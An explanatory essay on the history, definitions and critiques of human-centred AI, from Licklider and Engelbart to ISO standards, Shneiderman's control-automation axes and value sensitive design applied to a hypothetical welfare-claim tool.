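# Human-centred AI: what it means, how it is designed, and whether it should serve individual or collective goals

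## Where the idea of human-centred AI comes from

Human-centred artificial intelligence is the demand that people design and govern AI systems around human needs, values and control rather than around what the technology can do. Researchers use the phrase for both a way of designing such systems and the field that studies it. Governments use it for a policy principle, and EU documents use "human-centric" to mean much the same thing. The phrase came into wide use only after about 2018, but the idea dates back to around 1960, when a few American researchers began to ask how computers could help people think.

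### Computers as aids to thought

One of them was the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who soon afterwards took charge of the computing office at ARPA, the US defence research agency. His *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) modelled the partnership between people and computers on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can do without the other. He foresaw people setting the goals, forming the hypotheses, choosing the criteria and judging the results, while computers did the routine work that prepares for a decision.

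Licklider's evidence was a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting figures. He once spent several hours making six experiments comparable and then a few seconds seeing what they showed. One man observing himself is weak evidence, as Licklider admitted, but the division of labour he drew from it between people and computers has lasted.

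Licklider also noticed that in some large computer-centred systems, people were already helping the machines. The remaining operators mostly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate, and so were there "more to help than to be helped". Advocates of human-centred AI still make roughly this complaint, but they differ from Licklider on how long people should stay in charge. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He conceded that machines might one day outdo the brain at most things, and guessed that the partnership would be useful for 15 years before then, though it might be 10 or 500. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, instead treats human goal-setting as a requirement, and holds that people must keep ultimate authority over AI systems even when those systems work as collaborators.

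The engineer Douglas Engelbart set out the companion idea two years after Licklider, in a report for the US Air Force. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defines its title phrase as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their purpose, and solve it. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person and their tools, language and methods of work. A better computer was one part of that system, and he expected the quickest gains from pairing it with new ways of working.

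To illustrate this, he imagined an architect at a screen three feet across, designing a building with a computer he calls the "clerk". The clerk draws the excavation in the hillside and works out where people will crowd the corridors. It also calculates that one window will throw glare onto the nearby road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The drivers on that road never use the computer, but they are safe because the architect thought to check for glare.

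Engelbart wanted to help individuals for the sake of society. He was looking for the factors that limit how well individuals meet society's needs for problem solving, and he seems to have assumed that better-equipped individuals would leave society with fewer unsolved problems. Much of the later argument about human-centred AI is about whether helping individuals also helps society.

### From human-computer interaction to a standard

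According to Xu, engineers mostly used selection and training to fit people to machines before the Second World War, and began designing machines to suit people after it. Human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people work with computers and how to make that work easier, extended this approach to computing.

HCI developed alongside AI research but largely separately from it. In *AI and HCI*, Grudin (2009), who had worked for years as an HCI specialist in AI groups, attributes this separation partly to the two fields competing for the same funds and students. Around 1960, as early enthusiasm for AI faded, the managers of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory looked for other uses for their huge computers, and a graduate student, Ivan Sutherland, used one to build Sketchpad, which had the first graphical user interface. When AI funding shrank again in the mid-1970s, HCI flourished. Laboratories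 formed at Xerox PARC, IBM and the University of California San Diego, and the field's main professional group formed in 1982.

Besides funding, Grudin points to the two fields' different aims and methods. The founders of AI wanted to build a rival to human intelligence, and John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, recalled that the goal was to get away from studying human behaviour. HCI researchers believed that nobody can design a complex interaction from formal rules, and that designers have to test their interfaces on people early and often.

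The branch of HCI that Grudin describes concentrated on *discretionary* use, by people who chose to use a computer. These were programmers at first, and later the owners of home machines. They had influence over designers because they could stop using a product that served them badly. People subject to automated decisions usually lack this influence.

Human-centred design came out of this work during the personal computer boom of the 1980s, when, according to Xu, manufacturers were still building mainly for experts. The term "human-centred" also had a more political origin. Mike Cooley, an engineer whose trade was moving from the drawing board to computer-aided design, called for "human-centred systems" that would preserve workers' skills. Meanwhile, Scandinavian researchers and trade unions were giving workers a share in design decisions.

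The first international standard for human-centred design was *Human-centred design processes for interactive systems* (1999), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Its successor is ISO 9241-210, the part of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019) that deals with design. ISO defines human-centred design as a way of developing interactive systems that aims to improve their usability by focusing on how people use them and applying knowledge from ergonomics. It defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context. In practice, a team studies the users, their tasks and their surroundings, and uses the findings to write requirements. It then produces a design, tests it with users and repeats the process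 until the design meets the requirements.

ISO chose "human-centred" over "user-centred" to signal that people other than users count, but acknowledged in the same note that practitioners often treat the words as synonyms. Under the standard, designers should identify everyone the system can affect, directly or indirectly. But usability is about whether users reach their goals, and the evaluation that drives the design takes the user's point of view. ISO does list avoidance of harm from use among the qualities the approach can improve, but people other than users come in mostly at the start, when the team identifies who is affected.

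### What AI changed

This gap was tolerable for office software or a vending machine. AI systems widen it and also weaken the testing that is central to the practice.

The first problem is testing. Xu contrasts conventional systems, which follow fixed rules and give predictable outputs, with AI systems, which learn, whose behaviour may shift over time, and whose outputs are probabilistic and depend on context. The contrast is too neat in places. For example, Xu lists lifts and automated production lines among the systems in which a human always makes the final decision, which doesn't describe a lift well. Suppose a team tests a product on forty users, fixes the problems they run into, and releases it. If the product keeps learning from new data, or the supplier replaces the model six months later, the version in use is no longer the one those users tested. ISO calls for user feedback during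 operation and for long-term monitoring, which can address this, but teams then have to rely on monitoring much more than they did for software that didn't change after release.

The other difficulty concerns people who never use the system. ISO's ergonomists raised it in 2020 in a technical report on robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems, which the European standards committee adopted unchanged as CEN's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2022). They wrote that standards had so far rested on a paradigm of tool use, and that these systems need a new one. A tool has a user, but the report also covers systems that act on people who are not using them, such as a building that detects the mood of the people inside, or software that tailors adverts to a person who has not asked for anything. It is hard to see how a designer would run a usability test with people who do not know that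 they are interacting with anything. The ergonomists offered no solution and described their focus as "issues not answers".

ISO has been slow to provide answers. It reviewed ISO 9241-210 in 2025 and confirmed it unchanged, so the current text is still the 2019 edition, a minor revision of the 2010 one. ISO acknowledges in the introduction that the principles have not changed substantially since the 1999 standard. Separate guidance on AI, planned as Part 812 of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction*, was a committee draft whose comment stage closed on 31 August 2025. Its scope excludes philosophical, ethical and political issues, which is reasonable for ergonomists but leaves out the question of whom an AI system *ought* to serve.

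### How the term spread

Universities, companies and governments took up the phrase much faster than standards bodies revised their texts. *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) credits part of the spread to three organisations: the Partnership on AI (2016), the AI Now Institute (2017) and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (2019). The best-known individual advocate is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who drew on the work of Licklider and Engelbart to develop a framework that combines high automation with high human control.

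In *We're only human after all*, Ryan (2024), a critic of human-centred AI, searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for six spellings of the phrase. The search, run on 1 February 2023, returned 1,657 results, all but 18 from 2019 or later. Ryan also reports that at least 27 universities had set up laboratories, institutes or centres to promote the approach, and that IBM, Google and Microsoft had adopted it.

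International bodies took up the idea at about the same time. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, made human-centredness a core component of its 2019 principles for trustworthy AI, which more than 50 countries have since adopted. Ryan finds that the idea also guides documents from the G7, the G20, the United Nations, UNESCO and the World Bank. In Europe, it appears in the 2019 ethics guidelines of the EU's expert group on AI, the Commission's 2020 White Paper and the AI Act.

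These figures measure the spread of a phrase. A paper that mentions "human-centred AI" once in passing counts the same as one devoted to it, while Engelbart's report, which fits the idea better than much later work, would not count at all. The university list is also loose, since it includes Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which has a different word in its name. The search ended about two months after the release of ChatGPT, so it misses nearly everything written since chatbots reached a mass public. Still, the term went from 18 results to more than 1,600 in about four years, which is faster than any shared definition was likely to spread.

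### Whom a system touches, and whose goals it serves

Some of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish a system's users from the people it affects. For example, a doorbell camera may have software that recognises faces and sends alerts to a householder's phone. The householder is the *user*, a person who operates an AI system or receives its service directly. (ISO's definition is wider and includes the people who maintain the system.) A teenager who lives across the road is flagged as a stranger whenever he walks home late, and has twice had to explain himself to a police officer as a result. He is an *affected person*, someone whose life the system's output changes, whether or not they use it.

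A *stakeholder* is anyone with an interest in the system, including the householder, the teenager, the manufacturer, the courier firm that likes having proof of delivery, and the police who would like the footage. Listing stakeholders helps a team remember everyone, but it is less useful for deciding who matters most, because it puts the manufacturer's interest in sales alongside the teenager's interest in getting home in peace.

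An *individual goal* is what one person wants, or what is good for that person, considered apart from other people. The two can differ. The householder, for example, may want an alert for every movement outside but sleep worse because of the alerts.

A *collective goal* is an aim that someone attributes to a group, and the phrase has three senses. It can mean the sum of the members' interests, as when the camera company tunes its software to minimise the total value of parcels stolen along the street. It can mean an aim that the members hold jointly, as when the residents meet and agree to run a neighbourhood watch. Or it can mean a common good, a condition that benefits all members and that none can secure alone, such as a street where anyone can walk safely at night.

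An outcome can fit one of these senses without fitting the others. Total theft may fall while the cameras leave one teenager worse off. The residents may sincerely agree on a watch scheme that makes life miserable for the tenants of a single house. A street may become safe without anybody having aimed at it. ISO defines a goal as an "intended outcome", which suits the neighbourhood watch but not necessarily the total across residents, which nobody on the street need intend. So a company or a ministry that promises AI "for the community" has to specify which sense it means before the promise is definite.

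Licklider could write that men would set the goals without saying which men, because he was picturing one person working with one machine. When millions of people use a system and it affects millions more who do not, we have to ask which people that means. What does "human-centred" commit anyone to, now that the label is so popular? How do designers put it into practice, and how have policymakers interpreted it? And when the user, other people affected by the system and the group want different things, whose goals should count?

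## What "human-centred" claims, and disputes over the "human"

Advocates of human-centred AI agree that AI should serve people, and hardly anyone argues the opposite. Their definitions differ mainly in which systems they rule out.

### Four definitions

The best-known definition comes from *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020), where Shneiderman framed it as an answer to the ten-level scale of automation that the researchers Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. On this scale, more automation means less human control. Shneiderman denies that this trade-off is necessary. He treats human control and automation as separate axes and argues that designers should usually aim for high levels of both.

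A phone camera is high in both automation and human control. The software sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, while the photographer sees a live preview, frames the shot, and can tap the screen if the camera has focused on a bush instead of the person behind it. An airbag is high in automation and low in human control, which Shneiderman accepts because nobody has time to approve its release. MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, was also high in automation and low in control, but he considers its automation dangerously excessive. It depended on a single sensor, and its designers were so sure of it that they left it out of the manual. Pilots were not trained to override it.

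So a system's place on the axes doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. The airbag and MCAS differ in how well engineers understood the task and in whether a person had time to step in, and the axes measure neither. Later writers sometimes miss this. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats all systems with high autonomy and low control as a problem, using unsupervised high-speed trading as its example, but that would make the airbag a problem too.

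Shneiderman also works through four designs for a pump that gives patients pain relief:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger. A lock blocks repeat doses for 6 to 10 minutes and caps the total over 1 to 4 hours. | The patient squeezes a trigger. Sensors and machine learning choose the dose, and a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps. |
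| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine. | The machine chooses doses from body sensors, activity and the time of day. |

Shneiderman prefers the design at the top right. But the simpler trigger lets the patient decide how much to take, within limits, while the preferred pump leaves that decision to software after the patient makes a request. The patient may well be safer with the preferred pump, but arguably has less control, and the hospital has more. The "human control" axis does not distinguish between the two. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026) applies the same two axes to schools and concludes that teachers should keep control over consequential decisions. That may be right, but it again counts as human control without giving any to the pupil. There is also no objective way yet to measure a position on either axis, and Shneiderman lists such measures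 as future work.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Riedl, 2019) hardly mentions control in its definition, which requires that a system understand people, including their unstated social norms, and help people understand it. Riedl imagines a sick person who sends a robot to the pharmacy for a drug and wants it to return quickly. The robot walks behind the counter, takes the drug and comes home. It has followed its instructions using the least time and money, but it has robbed the pharmacy. Harrison and Riedl used this scenario to train software agents on written stories, rewarding them for staying close to the usual course of events. People in the stories mostly pay for their medicine, so the agents learned to pay without being told what stealing is.

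This definition rules out systems that take instructions too literally and systems that cannot give non-experts a usable account of what they did. It doesn't clearly rule out a system that understands people very well and exploits them. The explanation half of the definition also has a gap, because a plausible reason need not be the real one. Riedl proposes training a neural network to produce the reasons a person might give for the same action, and reports that such rationales make non-experts more trusting and more comfortable. They could therefore increase trust without making the system more trustworthy. Riedl leaves open how incorrect rationales affect trust.

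Xu's 2019 definition is a triangle of technology, human factors and ethics, and a human-centred system must address all three. A system that neglects ethics may harm people, one that neglects human factors will be adopted by few, and one that neglects technology may offer nothing new. Xu sets no minimum for any corner, so it is hard to name a design that the triangle rules out, except one that ignores a corner completely. A later maturity model, which Xu co-wrote, is more concrete. It grades organisations from level 1, where human-centred work depends on individual effort, to level 5, where it is part of the culture. Level 4 calls for measurable indicators such as fairness audits. But the model grades organisations rather than their products, so a company with excellent procedures can still sell a bad product.

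The computer scientist James Landay argues in *AI For Good Isn't Good Enough* (2023) that AI development has to be centred on users, communities and society from the start. He wants designers to test repeatedly with users, involve communities early in the design, and forecast wider effects on society throughout a project. Stanford HAI's *How Do We Design and Develop Human-Centered AI?* (2022) reports his example of self-driving cars. Designers have to get the console right for the rider, make the car work for cyclists and pedestrians, and ask transport experts what happens to a city full of such cars. Landay cited a Texas study that predicted more congestion as people moved further from work, and he asked whether the money should go to public transport instead.

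That is the most demanding of the four definitions, because a team that followed it might conclude that it shouldn't build the product. Landay doesn't say which level takes priority when a car suits its riders but clogs the city. In MBZUAI's *Reimagining AI design for a more human-centered future* (2025), he says the search for the right design processes is in its "really early days".

The doorbell camera that keeps flagging the teenager across the road would get a different assessment under each definition.

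| Definition | The camera fails if | Where the teenager comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Shneiderman | the householder cannot see, correct or switch off what the software does | through bias testing and outside oversight, not through the control axis |
| Riedl | it cannot tell a neighbour walking home from a prowler, or cannot explain an alert | as one of the people close to the system |
| Xu | its makers ignored usability, fairness or privacy | under ethics, with no set weight |
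| Landay | its makers tested it only on householders | as someone they should have involved early on |

### What practitioners understand by it

Academic usage is at least as varied as these four. Capel and Brereton reviewed more than 250 studies and, according to Xu's summary, found the label applied to work ranging from algorithmic models of human behaviour to participatory design.

In *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, Aung Pyae, a researcher at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, studied what practitioners understand by the term. He collected 81 definitions, drew 78 attributes from them and, with the help of 15 experts, cut these to 26. He then recruited 120 AI professionals and domain experts by email, social media and messaging apps to rate the importance of each attribute from 1 to 7. They came from Myanmar, Australia, Singapore, Germany, the UK, the US and elsewhere.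 Many worked in industry as project managers, developers or data scientists, and their knowledge of AI ranged from basic to expert.

"Human values" came top, with an average of 5.91, and is also at the centre of the EU expert group's definition. "Human control" came 13th, at 5.38, and only "human emotions" had a wider spread of answers. "Stakeholder engagement" (involving users, developers and communities in design) came 23rd, at 5.07.

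Respondents chose among attributes that Pyae supplied, so the survey shows what they approve of more than what they mean by the term. On average, they approved of every attribute. The lowest average was 4.82, well above the midpoint of the scale, and the averages span little more than one point. Pyae sorts the attributes into four tiers, but the cut-offs are less than 0.2 apart, and with 120 respondents each average has a standard error of about 0.1. This makes the tiers unreliable, although the difference between the highest and lowest averages is probably real. Pyae also notes that end users and policymakers are under-represented.

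Even so, the ranking is a little awkward for the advocates. Practitioners disagree about control, the basis of Shneiderman's whole definition. They also rank values first and engagement near the bottom, although engagement is how a team could learn what people outside it value. A team with those priorities would mostly rely on its own idea of other people's values.

### Which human?

Philosophers have examined the idea of a person behind human-centred AI. *Making sense of the 'Human' in human-centered AI* (2025) identifies five characteristics of the "human" in prominent writing on the subject: universalism (people are basically alike everywhere), individualism (the single person is the unit that counts), instrumentalism (things matter as means to ends), psychologism (what is important about people lies in their minds) and exceptionalism (humans stand apart from the rest of nature). The definitions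 in parentheses are the usual philosophical ones.

Some of these are easy to find. Desolda and colleagues, whom Xu quotes, give a clearly instrumental definition of human-centred systems, based on the goal of "increasing performances and satisfaction of humans in specified tasks". Psychologism fits Pyae's list, which includes cognition, emotions and behaviours. The charge of universalism is weaker, at least against Riedl, who stresses that people's expectations are often specific to their culture. Exceptionalism is harder to judge. Shneiderman bases his framework on the belief that people are different from computers, but one can believe that without thinking humans are special in any broader sense.

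The criticism most relevant to whose goals AI should serve is that human-centred AI is too individualistic, and this is partly right. Shneiderman writes of self-efficacy, mastery and creativity, which are goods for individuals. Wang, Cooper and Eby (2023), in *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence*, also interpret "human-centred" as mainly concerning effects on individuals. But Landay's levels and Xu's later work extend to society, so the criticism doesn't apply to the whole field.

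*Making sense of the 'Human' in human-centered AI* takes its remedy from Hannah Arendt, the twentieth-century political thinker, who saw human existence as essentially political, in that people live among others who differ from them, and act and speak together. (Ubuntu, the southern African philosophy in which people are people through other people, prompts a related objection.) On Arendt's view, the teenager would need more than a button for reporting false alerts. He and his neighbours would need a say in whether their street has these cameras at all. The argument adds something that the control axis leaves out, but it ends in a proposal for further research and gives designers no test for telling a good system from a bad one.

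Braun and Meacham (2024), in *A Plea for (In)Human-centred AI*, start from the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard's idea of the "inhuman". They want a broader view of the human that includes vulnerability and novelty, and they connect it to epistemic injustice, the wronging of people in their capacity as knowers, for instance by not believing them. Vulnerability is easier to apply to design. The pump Shneiderman favours requires the patient to squeeze a trigger, and he mentions in passing that such devices cause problems with young and old patients. A designer who started with patients too weak or confused to do this might build something else, perhaps with a role for a nurse or a relative. Novelty is harder to turn into a requirement, though it counts against any system that treats a person's past behaviour as a full guide to their future.

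### Are people already at the centre?

Ryan draws on Michel Foucault's *The Order of Things* to dispute advocates' claims about human-centred AI rather than their view of the person. He examined 20 texts and found five recurring claims: that merging human and artificial intelligence is desirable and unproblematic, that humans are not currently at the centre of AI development, that they should be, that AI is the next step in continuous human progress, and that more human control over AI will reduce harm, including bias.

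Ryan fears that as people merge with machines, those who cannot or will not join in may come to count as less than human. He can point to advocates such as Schmidt, who warns that people who don't use AI will be slower than those who do. The worry is reasonable for some of the rhetoric, but it applies little to a phone camera or a pain pump, which is the kind of thing Shneiderman means by augmenting people. Ryan also follows Foucault in seeing history as full of breaks, and concludes that AI may not improve matters at all. He may be right, but the claim about progress is easy to give up, since a hospital can want a safer pump without believing that history tends towards improvement.

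Ryan responds to the claim that humans are not at the centre by saying that people build AI for people, and that nobody calls themselves "machine-centred". He argues that to show existing values are not human enough, advocates would need a fixed account of human nature, and that one culture's account has often served as an excuse to look down on others. These arguments work better against the slogan than against a more modest claim about what developers measure. At the conference that Stanford HAI reported, Saleema Amershi of Microsoft Research pointed out that developers mostly optimise for accuracy. She described how police arrested and questioned a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic post, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them". This could happen without anyone at Facebook holding anti-human values. A standard accuracy score counts an error like this one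 the same as a harmless slip, and one can object to that without a theory of human nature.

Ryan raises a more fundamental doubt about whether humans *should* be at the centre, pointing to the damage that putting humans first has done to other species and the climate. Advocates can partly answer that people need a habitable planet, and Xu lists sustainability among the guiding principles, although mainly for the sake of human well-being. But this answer won't satisfy anyone who thinks animals matter in their own right.

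Ryan sees a contradiction when advocates blame biased systems on human data, designers and interpretation, and then recommend more human involvement. But these positions are consistent if different people are involved. A proofreader can catch an author's mistakes if they have the time, the information and some independence. Whether human overseers of AI have these things is an empirical question. Ryan's better point is that much of the harm comes from sorting people into categories in the first place. Giving the householder more control over a camera does not help a teenager who objects to being classified by it at all.

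*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) argues that AI is necessarily human-centred. Guest defines AI as any relationship between people and technology in which an artefact appears to do some human cognitive labour, so an abacus and an alarm clock both qualify. Such a relationship always involves a person, and often many others whom the user doesn't see, such as programmers and low-paid workers who refine a chatbot's output. For Guest, the important distinction is between three types of relationship. *Displacement* is harmful and typically leads people to lose skills. *Enhancement* is beneficial and typically gives them new ones. *Replacement* is neutral and typically leaves their skills unchanged. A relationship can belong to more than one type.

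Guest's clearest example is the pocket calculator. A child who can read numerals and press the keys, but has never learned to add, gets correct answers without learning to add. Guest counts this as displacement, and notes that the child will be stuck when the numbers are too long for the machine. An adult who already knows how to add can split up the sum or finish it on paper, so the adult saves time and loses little except perhaps some practice. The same object harms the child but not the adult, which is a strong argument for judging uses as well as products.

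The sorting itself is less secure. Guest describes the adult's calculator as "likely enhancement" in one place and as replacement in another. Guest also classes the alarm clock as a neutral replacement, although it replaced knocker-uppers, who went round waking workers. One of them, Mary Smith, was waking London dockers in 1931. Even if the change was neutral for the dockers, it can hardly have been so for the knocker-uppers.

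Guest also classes large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, as displacement when people use them instead of writing essays themselves. By the reasoning about calculators, an experienced writer who has a model draft a routine letter looks more like the adult than the child. Guest has other grounds for this classification, including the hidden labour and the greater difficulty of checking an essay than a sum. Those are serious concerns, but they don't show that every user loses a skill.

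Guest's main argument depends on taking "human-centred" to mean "involving humans". Advocates use the term to mean that human needs should have priority. A system can involve people at every stage without prioritising their needs, as Guest's own example of a sweatshop shows. Guest seems to accept this difference in the end, and asks the field to recognise displacement and act on it.

### Ranking designs without a sharp definition

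Defenders' best reply is that an ideal can be useful without being precise. Few people could define a healthy diet, but most can say which of two dinners is healthier. A broad ideal of human-centredness might similarly help a hospital choose a pump. A pump that patients can trigger themselves, up to a safe limit, is better than a drip that delivers the same dose however much pain they are in. An aeroplane is better when its pilots know about its automatic systems. Neither judgement depends on a theory of the human, so most of the philosophical objections don't affect either.

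This works when one design is at least as good as the other on every quality, which becomes rarer as the list of qualities grows. Suppose that two designs differ on *n* qualities, and that each design is equally likely to be better on each quality, independently of the rest. The chance that one design wins on all of them is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. For two qualities, such as control and automation, that is one half. For the nine guiding principles on Xu's current list it is 1 in 256, and for Pyae's 26 attributes it is about 1 in 33.5 million. Real qualities are not independent (usability and user-friendliness will nearly always agree), so the true odds are much better. Still, the more qualities a definition includes, the fewer designs it can rank, unless it also gives them weights. Xu acknowledges that principles conflict, for example when personalisation requires private data, and recommends balancing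 them according to context, so the definition alone does not settle such conflicts.

### What a definition has to exclude

Serafini, Barbosa and colleagues (2021) give a more precise definition in *On some foundational aspects of human centered Artificial Intelligence*. Under it, a human-centred agent collaborates with people rather than competing with them, has no goals that conflict with theirs, and always lets them intervene. Its actions must also be directly relevant to the people around it, so a system that steers a satellite falls outside the definition even if television viewers depend on it.

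These rules are specific enough to test, and both are hard to keep. Read strictly, the rule on intervention excludes airbags, which few people would want to give up. The rule about goals is even harder to keep. Serafini and colleagues use the decision to grant a mortgage as a clear example of an action that matters to a person. But a lending system that rejects an applicant works against that applicant's goal, and one that never rejected anyone would put other customers' savings at risk. When two people want incompatible things, any agent must conflict with at least one of them.

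A definition that guides design therefore has to exclude some products that a competent company would otherwise want to sell, but not the airbag. Ryan complains that firms can adopt the human-centred label while taking on very few obligations, and he is right about any definition that excludes no such products. Some advocates are willing to exclude them. At the Stanford HAI conference, Shneiderman said that people should shut down any system that isn't reliable, safe and trustworthy. But he gave no threshold, so a manufacturer can always claim that its product passes.

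The definition also has to say whose needs count and which needs take priority when they conflict. For the doorbell camera, a rule might ban companies from selling face alerts that bring the police to more than a certain number of innocent passers-by each year, even if householders like the alerts. Someone would have to choose that number, and the householder and the teenager would probably choose different ones.

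## How values become design requirements, and what this gains

Designers need a method to turn a broad ideal into a testable requirement, such as a limit on false alerts from a doorbell camera. The best-known method is value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began developing around 1990. Designers who use it identify the values at stake for the people a system affects and build them into technical choices. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines a value as something that a person or group considers important in life. This definition includes everyday preferences such as morning tea, but the paper concentrates on values with moral weight, such as privacy and fairness.

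### Three kinds of investigation

Value sensitive design combines three kinds of work. In a *conceptual* investigation, the team asks who has a stake in the system, which values are involved and what those values mean. In an *empirical* investigation, it studies the people concerned, for instance through interviews or experiments. In a *technical* investigation, it looks at how existing technology helps or hinders a value, or designs something that supports the value better. The team moves back and forth between the three, revising earlier work as it learns more.

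An early project applied the method to cookies, the small files that websites store through a visitor's browser. Friedman's team first worked out what informed consent to a cookie requires. The user must receive accurate information about likely benefits and harms, understand it, be competent to decide, choose freely, and have a clear opportunity to say no. The team then checked five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against these criteria. The browsers had improved since 1995, but in 1999 they still accepted every cookie by default, and neither told users what harm a particular cookie might do.

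So the team modified another browser, Mozilla, to list each cookie in a sidebar as it arrived, with third-party cookies in red and the rest in green. Users could click on a cookie to learn more about it or manage it. After trials of the design, the team added minimal distraction to its criteria for informed consent. If a browser asks for consent too often, people stop paying attention and accept or refuse by rote, as they do when they dismiss cookie banners without reading them.

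Friedman and colleagues also distinguish direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who don't but are still affected by it. In a medical records system, hospitals and insurers are direct stakeholders, but patients are often only indirect ones, and designers have tended to neglect their privacy. Since almost anyone could be an indirect stakeholder in something, Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people who are strongly affected and to large groups who are somewhat affected. This would include the teenager whom the doorbell camera keeps flagging, but it doesn't settle how to weigh him against a street of householders who each feel slightly safer.

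### From a value to a requirement

Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, combine value sensitive design with a *values hierarchy* taken from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel. The top level contains values, starting with four from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights: dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity. The next level contains norms, the properties or capabilities a technology should have to support each value. The bottom level contains requirements specific enough to build. For example, stakeholders might decide that privacy in a certain setting involves informed consent and confidentiality. Informed consent could then become a rule that the system processes nobody's data until they opt in, and confidentiality could become a particular kind of encryption.

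Nobody can deduce the lower levels of the hierarchy from the upper ones, because privacy might call for different norms in another setting. Each item exists *for the sake of* the one above it, perhaps as a means to it or because it removes an obstacle. Stakeholders have to argue for each link. This is the hierarchy's main advantage over a list of principles, because someone who disagrees with a design can point to the exact link they reject.

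Aizenberg and van den Hoven treat human rights as moral values rather than as law, so the resulting requirements may go further than the law. They also accept that sometimes no design will meet the requirements, and that the responsible choice is then not to use AI for the job, just as a car that fails safety standards should stay off the road.

### A welfare claim, worked through

Friedman and colleagues borrow an example from the usability expert Jakob Nielsen, who imagined a program that looks for fraudulent claims for unemployment benefit by asking applicants many personal questions and checking their answers for inconsistencies. The program could be very easy to use and still be unacceptable because it intrudes on applicants' privacy.

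Suppose that a city buys a tool that reads claims for income support and approves or refuses them. A warehouse worker loses his job in March. His last payslip includes €1,400 for unused holiday, which the tool mistakes for a regular monthly wage, and it refuses his claim. (The case and the thresholds below are invented, but the norms come from Aizenberg and van den Hoven.)

The value is dignity, which is too abstract to test directly, so Aizenberg and van den Hoven ask how people violate it. They take three answers from the philosopher Moshe Halbertal: humiliating people, by leaving them helpless or taking away their control over how others represent them; treating them as interchangeable means to an end; and treating them as superfluous. The warehouse worker's problem is mainly humiliation, because the city's records wrongly show him earning a wage and he may have no way to correct them.

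This suggests a norm that claimants must be able to contest a refusal effectively. According to Aizenberg and van den Hoven, claimants need a justification they can understand, the system must leave room for discretion in individual cases, and the burden of proof should fall first on whoever operates it. The city could turn this into the following requirements.

| Part of the norm | Requirement | Test |
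|---|---|---|
| Understandable reasons | The refusal letter gives every fact and rule behind the decision. | Twenty former claimants each read a letter. At least 18 can say which fact they would need to disprove. |
| Real reasons | Correcting the stated facts changes the decision. | A tester corrects them in a copy of the file and runs the claim again. |
| A usable way to object | Claimants can object by phone, by post or in person, without an online account. | Testers lodge an objection by each route. |
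| Discretion | A caseworker with the power to overturn the tool answers every objection within ten working days. | Testers lodge 50 objections and record who decided each one, when, and with what powers. |
| Burden of proof | The city pays the claim if it has no evidence for a disputed fact. | Testers include disputed claims with no supporting records. |

The check for real reasons addresses a weakness in Riedl's generated rationales, which can sound plausible without being the reason the system acted. If the worker's letter gives a monthly wage of €1,400 as the reason for refusing the claim, the tester relabels that sum as holiday pay and runs the claim again. If the tool still refuses it, the letter left something out.

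The hierarchy also helps claimants challenge later changes. If the city wants to close the phone line to save money, they can point out that the line exists for the sake of the right to contest decisions, which exists for the sake of dignity. The city then has to explain how people without internet access will contest decisions.

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee dignity, though. A letter that one claimant in five misunderstands would pass the 18-out-of-20 test about a fifth of the time. A larger panel would be more reliable, but someone still has to decide how much misunderstanding is acceptable. The tool could also pass every test in an office where the staff treat everyone who objects as a cheat.

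### Where the method needs judgement

Values can conflict. Suppose the tool refuses a claim because the claimant's partner earns too much. An understandable explanation would reveal the partner's pay, which the partner may have good reasons to keep private.

Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat most conflicts like this as constraints on the design rather than as a choice between two values. Van de Poel gave an example in a 2020 lecture, summarised in the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*. Dutch engineers planned to dam the Oosterschelde estuary to protect the land from flooding. Fishermen and environmental groups objected that this would destroy the saltwater ecosystem, so the engineers designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather. The city might find a similar compromise by telling the claimant only that household income is over the limit, and sending the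 partner a separate letter with the figures and a right to correct them. The claimant would still need the partner's help to check the decision.

Other conflicts are harder to resolve through design. If the city pays people while it considers their objections, it protects those whom the tool wrongly refused. But it also pays some people who aren't entitled to support, with money that could have gone to others in need. Faster reviews would reduce this cost, but someone would still bear part of it.

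A single value can also lead to conflicting requirements. Aizenberg and van den Hoven point out that an activity may have value beyond its immediate goal. A robot can lift a patient out of bed, but a nurse who does it also builds a relationship that makes the patient more likely to be honest about symptoms. By the same reasoning, dignity might require that a caseworker interview every claimant. But some claimants would find it humiliating to explain their debts to a stranger, and for them dignity might require a simple form instead of an interview. The city could offer both, but that would cost more.

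*How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from the EU farming technology project IoF2020, has a smaller version of this problem. Its norms for autonomy include supporting users' choices without steering them. One suggested requirement is to show the pros and cons of each option, but whoever writes that list can hardly avoid steering users a little.

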